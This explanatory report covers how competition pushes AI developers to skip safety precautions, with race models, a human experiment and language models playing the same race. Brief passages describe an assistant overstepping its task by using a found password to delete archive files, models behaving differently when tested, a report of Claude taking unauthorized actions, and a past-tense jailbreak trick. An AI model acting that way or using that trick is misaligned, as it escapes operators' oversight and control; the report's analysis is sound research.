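# Cutting Safety Corners Under Competitive Pressure in AI Development: Causes, and Harms to Fairness and Control

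## What counts as cutting a safety corner in AI development?

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Their models write text and software, answer questions and increasingly operate computers for users. Before selling a model, a developer can filter the material it learns from, test it for dangerous abilities and limit who may use it. Afterwards, the developer can monitor how the model behaves. These precautions take time, staff and computing power that the company could use to release its next model sooner.

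A developer cuts a safety corner when it shortens, skips or weakens a precaution that it knew of and had reason to take. Competitive pressure is the loss of money, standing or power that a developer expects from being later than a rival. Many researchers argue that this pressure leads developers to cut safety corners. *To regulate or not* (2019) presents a mathematical model of a race between AI developers. In the model, complying with safety requirements and obtaining ethical approvals takes time and effort, so a participant may have to skip some of these steps to move as fast as possible.

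### Where the claim comes from

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, is an early formal statement of the idea. It imagines several teams competing to build the first powerful AI, each with a reason to finish first "by skimping on safety precautions if need be". A journal version appeared in *AI and Society* in 2016. Shulman and Armstrong (2011) had earlier written about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI programs able to do AI research design their own successors.

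The 2013 model is based on the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no participant gains by changing its own choice alone. For example, the owners of two bakeries on one street might both prefer to close on Sundays, but if only one bakery closes, it loses its Sunday customers to the other, so both stay open. An equilibrium can therefore leave everyone worse off than an agreement would. Armstrong and colleagues describe how AI teams might reach such an equilibrium through a race to the bottom, in which each team repeatedly lowers its safety standards a little in response to the others doing the same.

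*Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?* (Conn, 2017) quotes the "Race Avoidance" principle, that teams developing AI should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety standards. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) lists corner-cutting on safety and governance as a risk both of an AI race and of merely describing AI development as a race.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), who all gave OpenAI as their affiliation, applied the argument to private companies in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. Part of their case concerns externalities, the costs of a decision that fall on people other than the one who makes it. Their example is a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen vehicles over a possible brake fault. Failing brakes can injure the people in the car, but also pedestrians who never bought anything from the company.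 Customers who fear for their own safety can buy another make, but these pedestrians have no such influence. Unless courts or regulators make the company pay for pedestrians' injuries too, it will tend to spend too little on preventing them.

Askell and colleagues wrote that competition could lead companies to underinvest in safety. Six years later one of them, Miles Brundage, warned that rapid development is already driving corner-cutting. His paper appears in Perry World House's collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). Checking such a claim requires knowing which precautions are part of making a model and what a company gains by skipping each one.

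### What a developer can save at each stage

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that drew on more than 100 experts, describes AI development as a series of stages that overlap in practice. In the first, developers collect an immense number of examples from across the internet, filter out harmful content, remove duplicates and try to balance topics and sources. This work can be labour-intensive, so a developer that does less of it saves mainly staff time. Doing it need not make the model less capable. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that filtering the training data made models resist hostile retraining for up to 10,000 steps without reducing their general performance. A shortcut at this stage is hard to fix later, because the surest remedy is to train the model again.

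Training has two parts. In pre-training, the model learns general patterns from billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then shapes its behaviour, for example by rewarding the answers that people prefer. Post-training needs less computing power but a lot of human labour, and developers typically alternate between adjusting the model and testing it until it meets their specification. A company in a hurry can save labour and computing power by doing fewer rounds or lowering the specification.

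The next safeguard is pre-deployment evaluation, in which the developer or an outside body tests a model before it is released or used inside the company. Running standard tests costs a frontier developer relatively little. *AutoformBench* (2026), which tests how well models translate advanced mathematics into a language that a computer can check, cost about $125,600 for 3,069 runs on nine models, or some $14,000 a model. It measures ability, not safety, but its cost gives an idea of the scale. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that one coding test costs thousands of dollars to run on some models, and warned that rising prices strain small academic groups. By comparison, Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

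A large company that tests less mostly saves time and scarce expertise. Red-teaming, in which specialists attack a model to find its weaknesses, works best when they adapt their methods to each system. It can also require special access to the model. This work delays the product's release, and a less cautious competitor may win customers in the meantime.

Managers then decide on release. Many companies have a safety framework, a set of written rules on which tests and safeguards their models need before training or release can continue. Managers can compare the results with those rules and then release the model, delay it, add a filter that blocks harmful requests, or open it to a few selected partners first. The developer usually publishes a system card with the release, a report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards. The company can cut a corner at this stage without any technical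 work, by accepting a test result that would otherwise have led it to send the model back for repair. It then avoids the whole delay.

Some faults appear only once people use the product, so developers also monitor models after release. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which models trained to sound warm or empathetic became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. These models still scored about as well on standard tests as more reliable ones. To find such faults, a developer needs staff to study complaints and patterns of use, and more staff to correct the model. A developer that monitors less can move those people to its next model.

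AI companies often use their own models internally before any public release, for example to write code or run experiments. Precautions for this internal deployment include restricting what the model can reach and checking what it does, which can take a lot of computing power and staff time. *Will Anthropic slow down?* (Heath, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, its expanded monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the activity it monitors, which is only part of the company's internal use. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams, while product teams paused work on new features. Both companies took these precautions, so the figures give a rough idea of the computing power and staff time a competitor could save by skipping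 them. Outsiders would have difficulty noticing, because they know little about how companies use their models internally.

### Bias, fairness and loss of control

Critics of the AI race say the first precautions to suffer are checks for bias and fairness, and work on keeping AI systems under human control.

Bias is a systematic difference in how a system treats different groups of people, or in how well it works for them. If a phone's dictation software gets one word in twenty wrong for speakers with one accent and one word in five wrong for speakers with another, it is biased, whether or not anyone intended it. Askell and colleagues mention higher-stakes cases, in which biases learned from large datasets have distorted credit and criminal justice decisions.

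Fairness means meeting a stated standard that defines which differences between groups are unacceptable. There are several such standards, and they can conflict. Suppose a bank has 100 loan applicants from each of two groups, and 80 in the first group and 60 in the second would repay. If the bank could predict repayment perfectly, it would approve those 80 and 60. That would meet the standard that everyone who would repay gets a loan, but not the standard that both groups have the same approval rate. To approve 70 in each group, the bank would have to refuse ten people in the first group who would repay and lend to ten in the second who would not. A developer therefore has to choose a standard before it can test for fairness.

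Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside what its operators authorised, in a way they cannot promptly detect, correct or stop. For example, an AI assistant asked to delete duplicate messages from a shared office mailbox might find a password, open the company archive and delete files there all night. If the staff discover this only in the morning, they have lost control of the assistant for those hours. If someone notices the first wrong deletion and stops the program, it is an ordinary malfunction. Bengio and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for scenarios where systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. The broader definition is more useful for judging precautions because monitoring has to catch small incidents as well as catastrophic ones.

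### A test in three parts

A developer cuts a safety corner when it omits or weakens a precaution that it knows is needed. Such a case supports the claim that competition causes corner-cutting only if the developer was responding to a rival's progress, because a company with no rivals may also skip tests to save money.

Outsiders can sometimes use published documents to show that a developer skipped a safety measure. If a company's safety framework requires a test and the system card for its new model does not mention it, the company should explain why. The framework is also evidence that the company knew the test was needed, since it wrote the requirement itself.

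Motive is usually the hardest to prove, in part because the evidence is inside the company. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers know which safety problems arose during development and how their models performed on internal tests, but keep much of this private, sometimes for legitimate reasons such as protecting trade secrets. Motives are also mixed, since a launch date may reflect a competitor's announcement, a promise to investors and a shortage of computing power. And because frontier developers almost always have rivals, nobody can observe how the same company would have decided without them.

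A release that follows a competitor's by a few days is at most weak evidence of competitive pressure, because the company may have set the date months earlier. An internal message giving the rival's launch as the reason for shortening a test would be much stronger evidence, as would a published rule that lets the company relax a safeguard once a competitor has gone ahead without it. A perceived lead, the belief that one developer or country is ahead of another, can supply the motive for cutting corners even when the belief is false.

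The test also excludes several things that look like corner-cutting from outside, such as failing to check for a weakness that nobody yet knew about. For example, researchers have shown that putting a harmful request into the past tense can get around a model's safety training. A developer that didn't check for this before it was discovered was not cutting a corner, but one that knows of the weakness and skips the check today may well be.

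Honest error is a different case, in which the developer took the precaution but drew the wrong conclusion. This is easy to do because models can increasingly detect when they are being tested and may then behave differently. Askell and colleagues add that a company may underinvest in reducing risk because it is over-confident that its system is safe. Competition could plausibly increase that over-confidence, since a company in a hurry has an incentive to believe favourable safety results. That would also be a harm of competition, but it would not meet the condition of knowledge.

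The most disputed cases are defensible trade-offs. Almost any product could be a little safer if its developer gave up something else. A lower speed limit for self-driving cars would reduce the danger but also make the cars less useful, and a manufacturer has not cut a corner just because it lets its cars go faster than walking pace. Askell and colleagues consider development responsible if most people would find the risks tolerable, given how severe the harm could be, and if the evidence behind the risk estimates is also acceptable. A developer that releases a model with too little evidence to judge its risks therefore falls short of this standard, even if the model later proves harmless.

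The standard is loose, since people disagree about what risk is tolerable and few have seen the test results. In practice, developers apply it to themselves. Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for validating a developer's decision to accept a risk before release.

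## Why would a developer that fears a disaster still skimp on safety?

A developer that skips a precaution adds to a danger that it also faces. It may skip the precaution anyway because it fears losing to a rival, and because its own caution doesn't make the rival's system safer. Researchers have built several mathematical models of this choice to work out how much safety developers would give up under stated conditions.

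### A race between teams

In the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues, each of n competing teams has a capability c, a number for how good it is at building AI. Every value between 0 and a maximum, μ, is equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. For example, a team with capability 1.2 that takes every precaution scores 0.2 and loses to a less capable team with capability 0.8 and safety 0.5, which scores 0.3.

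The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. In the example, the winning team's AI is as likely to cause a disaster as to work as intended. The losing team's precautions make no difference.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how bad a rival's success is for the team, from 0 (as good as its own success) to 1 (as bad as a disaster).

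In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research in 2013 was close to this case, because researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. The teams all face the same choice, so in equilibrium they choose the same safety level s, and each of the n teams wins with probability 1/n.

To find that level, suppose one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε while the others keep theirs. This has a benefit and a cost for the team:

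- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to the team on average and losing is worth s(1 − e), so winning in a rival's place gains it the difference, se. The benefit is ε × se/μ.
- It would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases a disaster is now more likely by ε. The cost is ε/n.

The team keeps lowering its safety as long as the benefit exceeds the cost. The two are equal when se/μ = 1/n, which gives:

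s = μ/(en)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams take full precautions, because s cannot exceed 1. The probability of a disaster is 1 − s.

Suppose μ = 1.5 and two teams with enmity 1 both start at full safety. If one team lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01/1.5, or about 0.0067. Winning is worth 1 and losing is worth 0, so the benefit is also about 0.0067. The cut adds a 0.01 risk of disaster if the team wins, but the team would win only half the time, so the expected loss is 0.005. Both teams therefore start cutting. As they continue, winning becomes less valuable, since the winner is more likely to cause a disaster. At s = 0.75, the benefit of another cut has fallen to 0.005, the same as the expected loss, and the teams stop. The risk of disaster is then 25%.

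With five teams, a cut improves a team's chance of winning by as much as before. But each team now expects to win only one time in five, so it seldom suffers from its own carelessness. The teams keep cutting until s falls to 0.3, which leaves a 70% risk of disaster. With two teams and enmity 0.5, a team would gain about 0.0033 from the first cut and lose 0.005, so neither team cuts safety.

| Teams | Enmity | Safety level | Risk of disaster |
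|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 25% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.30 | 70% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 40% |

The five teams with enmity 0.5 all consider a disaster much worse than a rival's success. Yet each gives up a little safety for a better chance of winning, and together they create a 40% risk of disaster.

The teams also do worse by their own standards. In the first example, each has an expected value of 0.375 in equilibrium, compared with 0.5 if both took full precautions. Neither can reach 0.5 alone, because a team that returned to full safety would lose more often to a rival that still cut corners.

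When the maximum capability μ is high, differences in ability usually decide the race, and a team gains little by dropping precautions. When μ is close to zero, the teams are almost equally able and the only equilibrium is to take no precautions. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest steering research towards methods that offer little reward for taking risks. They also suggest reducing enmity, for example through joint projects, and encouraging teams to merge. Because μ and e can't be measured in any obvious way for a real company, the percentages illustrate the mechanism and are not estimates of actual risk. The results also change when teams know their own or each other's capabilities.

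### The collective action problem

Askell and colleagues make a similar argument about companies that sell products. They assume each company would rather finish first than second, and second than third. A company that spends less on safety can develop faster and improve its expected place, which can start a race to the bottom. Once all companies have cut safety spending, they are in roughly the same order as before, but all their systems are riskier.

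This is a collective action problem, like the one facing the two bakeries that both stay open on Sundays. Some such problems benefit the public. Companies in a price war would all earn more if none of them cut prices, but the cuts save their customers money. A race to cut safety is more like pollution, because some of the harm falls on people outside the industry.

Askell and colleagues argue that companies could reduce their investment in safety until winning is "barely of net positive value" for the winner, even after counting everything it gains by being first, including its reputation, scarce data and staff, and customers who find it hard to switch. The winner might even release a system it thinks is worse than no system at all, because a rival's release would be worse still for the company.

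For simplicity, they assume that companies care only about profit, although they do not find this plausible. They expect other motives, such as a wish to benefit people, to push mostly towards caution. The 2013 model gives a reason to doubt that. A developer may believe that a rival would misuse powerful AI or build it carelessly. In the model, this is high enmity, which lowers safety. Concern for the public can therefore lead a developer to cut corners if it trusts itself much more than its rivals.

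The argument applies to any industry where speed is valuable, yet drug companies do not generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think this is because regulation, liability and market forces make drug companies pay for more of the harm they cause.

### What changes when more firms compete

Much of the recent work concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that could perform a wide range of cognitive tasks at or beyond human levels. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first. Safety lowers the risk of an existential catastrophe, which they call doom, but means the firm reaches AGI later.

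In the model, when the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms together put more into speed and less into safety, so development is faster and the risk of doom is higher. The added competition explains this result, because the industry as a whole has no more resources than before.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that when the number of firms exceeds a critical level, the expected value of achieving AGI turns from positive to negative, yet firms keep racing. In an article from the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026), Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it had joined the race, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

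A simple example shows how this can be rational. Suppose AGI has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe, which would mean a loss of 300 for every firm. If there is no catastrophe, AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it. That firm's average payoff is 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 300, or −20. A firm that stays out while its rival builds AGI faces the same risk with no chance of the prize, so its average payoff is −90. A firm that is sure its rival will go ahead therefore does better by trying to build AGI first, even though both firms would prefer that nobody built it.

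According to UChicago Harris, this may explain why some AI leaders warn about the technology and call for regulation while investing billions of dollars in it. A rule for the whole industry would relieve the pressure on each firm. The behaviour fits the model but is weak evidence for it, because a company might also talk about danger to make its products sound powerful, or call for rules that it expects to hurt smaller competitors more than itself.

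Giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner. It also increases the risk of doom when the number of firms is above the critical number, but below that number it can reduce the risk, because firms spend some of the extra resources on safety. Limiting every company's computing power could therefore make an industry with few firms less safe.

Models disagree about whether more competitors make the danger worse. An earlier paper by one of the same three economists, Polborn (2025), studies a contest for a prize in which additional players reduce recklessness. In his introduction, he compares the situation to that of the American and German nuclear weapons projects in 1942. In this model, only the most reckless player determines which levels of activity can be an equilibrium. As in the other models, danger appears once a developer has a rival.

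### The prize and the shared danger

A company in a race has two separate reasons to go too fast. It wants the prize for being ahead, and it bears only part of the risk it creates. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to work out how much each reason contributes.

The model has three identical companies and covers a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company uses its computing power to serve customers, make its models more capable, and do safety research. The safety share stays at 5%, and the company chooses only how much goes to capability research. A company that goes faster cuts safety by giving its safety researchers less time to learn before each more capable model arrives.

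Finishing first improves a company's chance of winning the prize but does not guarantee it. When three companies are level, each has a one in three chance, while a company one year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other has a 55% chance. A catastrophe at any company destroys the future profits of all three. A company that speeds up therefore bears only about a third of the expected loss from the danger it adds.

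In Gan's main scenario, three competing companies put 50% of their computing power into capability research. The takeoff period lasts 18 months, and the probability of catastrophe is 75%. A common rule would limit all three companies at once. The rule that is best for them as a group cuts capability research to 0.06% of computing power, lengthens the takeoff period to 69 months and lowers the probability of catastrophe to 6%. This rule is chosen without counting harm to anyone else, so the companies are racing too fast even by their own standards.

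Gan explains the difference by asking how much safer a month's delay must make the industry before a company will accept it. He measures this as a reduction in the total hazard over the takeoff period. For a competing company, the minimum reduction is:

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here N is the number of companies, and r is the monthly discount rate, which measures how much a company dislikes waiting for its profits. κ (kappa) measures how strongly an early arrival improves the odds of winning, and π (pi) is the prize's share of everything the companies stand to gain. With N = 3, r = 0.25%, κ = 7.5% and π = 0.5, the total is about 8.3% a month: 0.25% comes from waiting for profits, 0.5% from each company bearing only a third of the danger it adds, and 7.5% from the prize. Under a common rule, only the 0.25% for waiting remains, so the companies accept any month of delay that reduces the hazard by at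 least that much.

Gan then removes each cause from the model in turn:

| What pushes companies to go faster than the common rule | Computing power for capability research | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| The prize and the shared danger | 50% | 75% |
| The shared danger only | 0.33% | 12% |
| The prize only | 3.1% | 33% |
| Neither | 0.06% | 6% |

The gap between racing and the common rule is 69 percentage points. Taking away the prize first lowers the probability from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap. If Gan first makes each company bear the whole danger it adds, the probability falls to 33%. Taking away the prize then lowers it to 6%, which closes only 39% of the gap. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. A company that bears a third of the danger gives three times as much weight to everything it gains from speed, including the prize. Averaged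 over both orders, the prize accounts for 65% of the gap.

The prize matters less if AI is less dangerous. When Gan assumes a 25% probability of catastrophe at full speed, the prize accounts for 69% of the gap if he removes it first. On average it accounts for 44%, less than the shared danger does.

Both causes would disappear if every company published its capability findings immediately. No company could get ahead of the others, and each company's findings would advance the whole industry, with all the danger that brings. In the model, the companies slow down to the pace of the common rule. In practice, companies publish late and keep some research private. Immediate publication would also help foreign rivals, whom Gan leaves out.

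All these figures depend on scenario judgments, not measurements, and Gan calls them illustrative. The 18 months and the 75% come from an example by the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts about AI. Gan also assumed that competing companies spend 50% of their computing power on capability research, and chose κ to make the model produce that number. This choice attributed to the prize whatever the other causes could not explain, which is the main reason the prize accounts for so much of the 8.3%.

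The model also fails under some plausible assumptions. If the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, or the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, no value of κ produces the assumed 50%. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers that report median probabilities of 5 to 10%, but argues that his figure should be higher than most estimates because it applies only to a world already moving at full speed. Doubling the takeoff period to 36 months leaves the main results much the same.

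### How much speed does less safety buy?

These models all assume that safety takes time or resources that a developer could use to go faster. Askell and colleagues point out that safety work may also help development. Their argument requires only that it helps less than the company's other uses for the money.

A large company may gain almost no advantage over its competitors by skipping a cheap precaution, such as a standard test. If competition is why companies cut precautions, we would expect them to cut mainly those that delay a release, such as a long test by outside specialists.

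Gan's formulas suggest that if one of the three companies moved its whole 5% safety share into capability research, it would finish only about half a month earlier in an 18-month race, and its chance of winning the prize would rise by less than one percentage point. If it instead delayed its arrival by three months for testing, its chance would fall from 33% to about 29%. The numbers are illustrative, but they show why a company might keep its safety team and still refuse to wait for its results.

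Deciding to race can also make safety work less useful. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses a simple picture in which a developer is safe as long as its models stay below the highest level of capability it could handle safely. Tests help the developer judge how close it is to that limit, but they are of little use if it will not slow down whatever the results. Managers who have decided to race may therefore see testing as a waste of time, even though their decision is what made it one.

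### Does one winner take most?

Askell and colleagues accept that coming second may be nearly as good as coming first, which would give a developer less reason to hurry. A company that enters a market later can learn from the leader's research, see what customers want and wait until the regulations are clear. Some business researchers argue that these advantages often outweigh those of being first. Askell and colleagues therefore limit their argument to more pessimistic scenarios, in which being first brings at least a moderate advantage.

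*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) gives several reasons to expect such an advantage in AI. Users' questions and corrections help a company improve its model, which attracts more users. A company with better models can use them to write software and develop the next model faster. Customers find it harder to leave once an AI assistant has learned their habits and become part of their work.

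These advantages may not last. RAND, a research organisation, has examined when an early lead in AGI would bring lasting economic dominance. On one view, the lead tends to shrink over time because rivals can invest, imitate the leader and move their resources.

How much companies value being first greatly affects how hard they race. In Gan's model, halving κ, so that an early arrival counts for half as much, reduces the share of computing power used for capability research from 50% to 8% and the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 49%. Doubling κ raises the share to 95%, the most the model allows, and the probability to 81%. A modest error about the value of being first could therefore make the race much faster or much slower.

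AI companies might also compete indefinitely to stay ahead, as Askell and colleagues note, without any of them winning for good. They would still have a reason to hurry, but a company with a large lead would have less reason to give up safety for speed than one with a close rival.

### What developers know about the danger

Unlike the teams in the 2013 model, real developers don't know exactly how much risk they add by dropping a precaution. Askell and colleagues wrote in 2019 that ways to measure the expected harm from an AI system were extremely limited, partly because researchers could not fully explain the decisions of complex models.

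Mistakes about the danger can have large effects. Armstrong and colleagues do not cover this case, but their calculation is easy to adapt. The two teams with enmity 1 settled at a safety level of 0.75. If both believed that dropping precautions was only half as dangerous as it really is, each further cut would seem to add half as much risk, and winning would seem more valuable because disaster would look less likely. The benefit of cutting further would outweigh the apparent added risk at every safety level below 0.75, so the teams would drop every precaution. They would believe the risk of disaster was 50%, but in the model it would be 100%.

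Developers that are unsure whether a product is safe may also wait for someone else to find out. Choi and colleagues model two firms that each have a product that may be unsafe. A firm can release its product immediately and see whether it causes harm, or test it first, which reveals less. If the danger is fairly low and being first is valuable, both firms may release too early, although they would earn more in total by waiting. If the danger is higher, each may hold back and let the other try its product on the public. If it is higher still, neither releases, whether or not they compete. Fear of a disaster can therefore stop a race, but only when firms believe the danger is high enough.

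A firm may also release early because it expects its rival to. Choi and colleagues find that in some cases, both firms would wait if each expected the other to wait, but both release early if each expects the other to. They call this a race driven by the fear of missing out. A race is more likely when the firms use similar technology. If one firm's product turns out to be safe, the other's probably is too, so a firm that waited would face a strong competitor that was already established.

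*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can change their speed at any time. Both become more capable while safety research gradually raises the safe level of capability. Once the leading firm passes that level, both risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. In one pattern of behaviour, the leader goes a certain distance beyond the safe level and then pauses until safety research or its rival catches up, while the firm behind never pauses. If the firms are tied, both pause when they are only a little beyond the safe level but keep racing when they are far beyond it.

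According to Gan's summary of the results, the two firms can keep racing forever when risk is low, but not when it is high. Pausing is also harder to sustain when the firms can hide how capable their systems are, because neither can be sure whether it is ahead.

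## How does believing that someone is ahead change what developers risk?

A company that cannot see its rivals' unreleased models has to guess who is ahead. If it believes a rival is ahead, it may drop safety precautions to catch up. It may also release a model before finishing safety tests if it believes its own lead is only a few weeks, because a delay could let a rival overtake it.

Researchers have long known that competition encourages risk-taking. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022), a draft paper on rivalry between states, points out that researchers had focused much less on how a country's position in a race affects the risks it takes.

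### When teams know how strong they are

Armstrong and colleagues compare three cases in their 2013 model. In the first, nobody knows anyone's capability, and two teams with enmity 1 and a maximum capability of 1.5 face a 25% risk of disaster.

In the second case, each team knows its own capability, x, but not its rival's. In equilibrium it chooses this safety level, or 1 if the formula gives more:

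s(x) = x/(en − e + 1)

When two teams have enmity 1, each chooses a safety level equal to half its capability. A team with capability 0.4 chooses 0.2, and one with capability 1.4 chooses 0.7. The weaker team takes fewer precautions because it will probably lose, so its carelessness will seldom cause a disaster.

Stronger teams give up part of their advantage to be safer, so scores now lie between 0 and 0.75, half the range of 1.5 in the first case. A small cut in safety therefore improves a team's chance of winning by twice as much as before. Even a team with the highest possible capability chooses a safety level of only 0.75, the level that both teams chose when they knew nothing. The stronger team always wins, and its capability averages 1.0, so its average safety level is 0.5 and the risk of disaster is 50%.

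In the third case, both teams know both capabilities. The stronger team still wins, but its safety level now depends on its lead, the difference between the two capabilities:

leader's safety = lead/e

Suppose the leader has capability 1.0 and its rival has 0.8. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, it would score 0.5. The rival could beat that score by lowering its own safety to just under 0.3. Its AI would then have almost a 30% chance of working, which is better for the rival than losing. To prevent this, the leader lowers its safety to 0.2. The rival could now catch up only by dropping every precaution, which would make a disaster certain, so it has nothing to gain and the leader wins with an 80% risk of disaster.

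With a lead of 0.8, the leader can keep its safety at 0.8 for the same reason, and the risk is only 20%. A large lead lets the leader be cautious because the rival cannot make up the difference by being reckless. But large leads are uncommon in this example. About a quarter of pairs of teams are less than 0.2 apart, and only one pair in nine is far enough apart for the leader to take full precautions. The average risk over all pairs is 52%.

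| What the two teams know | Risk of disaster at enmity 1 | Risk of disaster at enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 25% | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 50% | 33% |
| Both capabilities | 52% | 30% |

At enmity 0.5, the last two rows change order. A rival that minds losing less is easier to deter, so a team with a lead of 0.2 can now choose a safety level of 0.4, and a team with a lead of 0.5 can take full precautions. The order changes back if capability matters more. With a maximum capability of 3 and enmity 0.5, the risk is 8% when teams know only their own capability and 16% when they know both. The winner takes risks in the first case only if both teams are weak, which is rare when capabilities vary widely, but in the second case it does so whenever the teams are close in capability.

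Armstrong and colleagues assume that the teams' information is accurate, but their rule can also be used to calculate how a mistaken belief changes the risk. If a leader that is 0.8 ahead believes it is only 0.2 ahead, it chooses a safety level of 0.2. The risk of disaster rises from 20% to 80%, although the rival is no closer. The opposite mistake lowers the risk. A leader that is 0.2 ahead but believes it is 0.8 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.8. A rival that sees this can win with a safety level just under 0.6, so the overconfident leader loses the race, but the risk is about 40% instead of 80%.

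The model is always safest when teams are ignorant of capabilities, which seems to favour secrecy. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams keep their knowledge private when enmity or the importance of capability is high. But they also warn that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust an agreement needs, and in a later model of firms that can pause, hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain.

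### An experiment with people

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paid people to play a similar race online. They matched participants in pairs, and each participant played a company developing a technology. In every round, both players chose safe or unsafe development at the same time, under these rules:

- A safe choice moves a player forward one step, and an unsafe choice one and a half steps.
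- If both players choose safe, each earns 1 point. If both choose unsafe, each earns 2. If they differ, the unsafe player earns 2.4 and the safe player 0.6.
- The race lasts at least five rounds. From then on, there is a 20% chance after each round that it ends.
- The player with the most steps wins 100 points. Tied players get 50 each.
- The winner, or each tied player, may suffer a setback and lose everything. The probability is the share of rounds in which that player chose unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

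Each pair played with one of the three maximums throughout. Players could see each other's previous choices, progress and risk, and 100 points were worth £2.

In a nine-round race with the 90% maximum, players are tempted to make an unsafe choice. Two players who always choose safe tie with 59 points each. If one of them makes a single unsafe choice, that player wins by half a step and can expect about 99 points, allowing for a 10% risk of a setback, while the other gets about 9. If both always choose unsafe, they also tie, but each can expect only about 7 points.

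The researchers registered their main hypotheses before collecting data. They predicted that people would choose safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that a person's general attitude to risk, measured by a choice between six gambles, would affect their choices in the race. The data supported neither prediction. Players chose unsafe about 56% of the time at both risk levels, and their choice of gamble did not predict their choices in the race.

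Fernández Domingos and Han added the group with the 10% maximum after people behaved differently than their original model predicted. These players chose the unsafe option 64% of the time, and the difference from the other two groups was statistically significant. Players therefore responded to danger, but making a high risk even higher had no visible effect.

Across 2,888 decisions by 338 people from 172 pairs, the clearest other pattern was that players responded to their rivals. A rival's unsafe choice roughly doubled the odds that a player would choose unsafe in the next round, so a player who would otherwise have done so half the time would do so about two-thirds of the time. People who began with an unsafe choice were also somewhat more likely to make unsafe choices later.

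The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker, although the paper's title is about it. When both players had just chosen safe, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to unsafe. A pattern this strong would appear by chance 4.8% of the time, just under the usual 5% threshold, but only if the analysis accounts for each player's first choice. Without that, the figure is 11.3%. The pattern also disappears when the player's own last choice was unsafe. In the type of analysis the researchers registered in advance, the effects of the rival's last choice and of race position both narrowly miss the 5% threshold.

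These findings are exploratory, meaning the researchers did not commit to testing them before they saw the data. Someone who checks 20 unrelated patterns can expect one to pass the 5% significance threshold by luck. The response to a rival's choice is the more believable of the two results because it is strong in most versions of the analysis and agrees with earlier experiments on repeated games, in which people often copy their partner's last move. The effect of falling behind is a reasonable hypothesis for a new experiment, but this one did not establish it.

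A more basic limit is that the experiment cannot show whether people would have been more careful without competition, because every participant had a rival and played for the same prize. It also left out externalities, since the danger fell only on the player who took the risk. Real developers could be less careful than these players were because some of the harm would fall on others.

### Language models in the same race

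*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) used the same two-player rules with language models as the players. Fernández Domingos and Han were among the researchers. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe option 17% of the time, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano 54%. Three Gemini models from Google ranged from 73% to 83%. People were near the middle at 56%, but varied much more from one player to another than most of the models did.

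The models also differed in what they responded to. The rival's last choice was the best predictor of what both people and Claude Sonnet 5 did next. It was a poor predictor for GPT-5-nano, which responded mainly to the distance between the players.

Pham and colleagues also ran races with three to five players, in which GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe option 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading. This fits the idea that developers take more risks when they fear falling behind. But when the prompt described the company's executive as a strong risk-taker, the pattern reversed, to 50% when last and 63% when leading. The researchers suspect this is partly because the rules let players advance faster by making unsafe choices, so the leaders include many that were already reckless. GPT-5.4-nano chose the unsafe option about 85% of the time whatever its position, unless the prompt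 gave the executive a particular attitude to risk.

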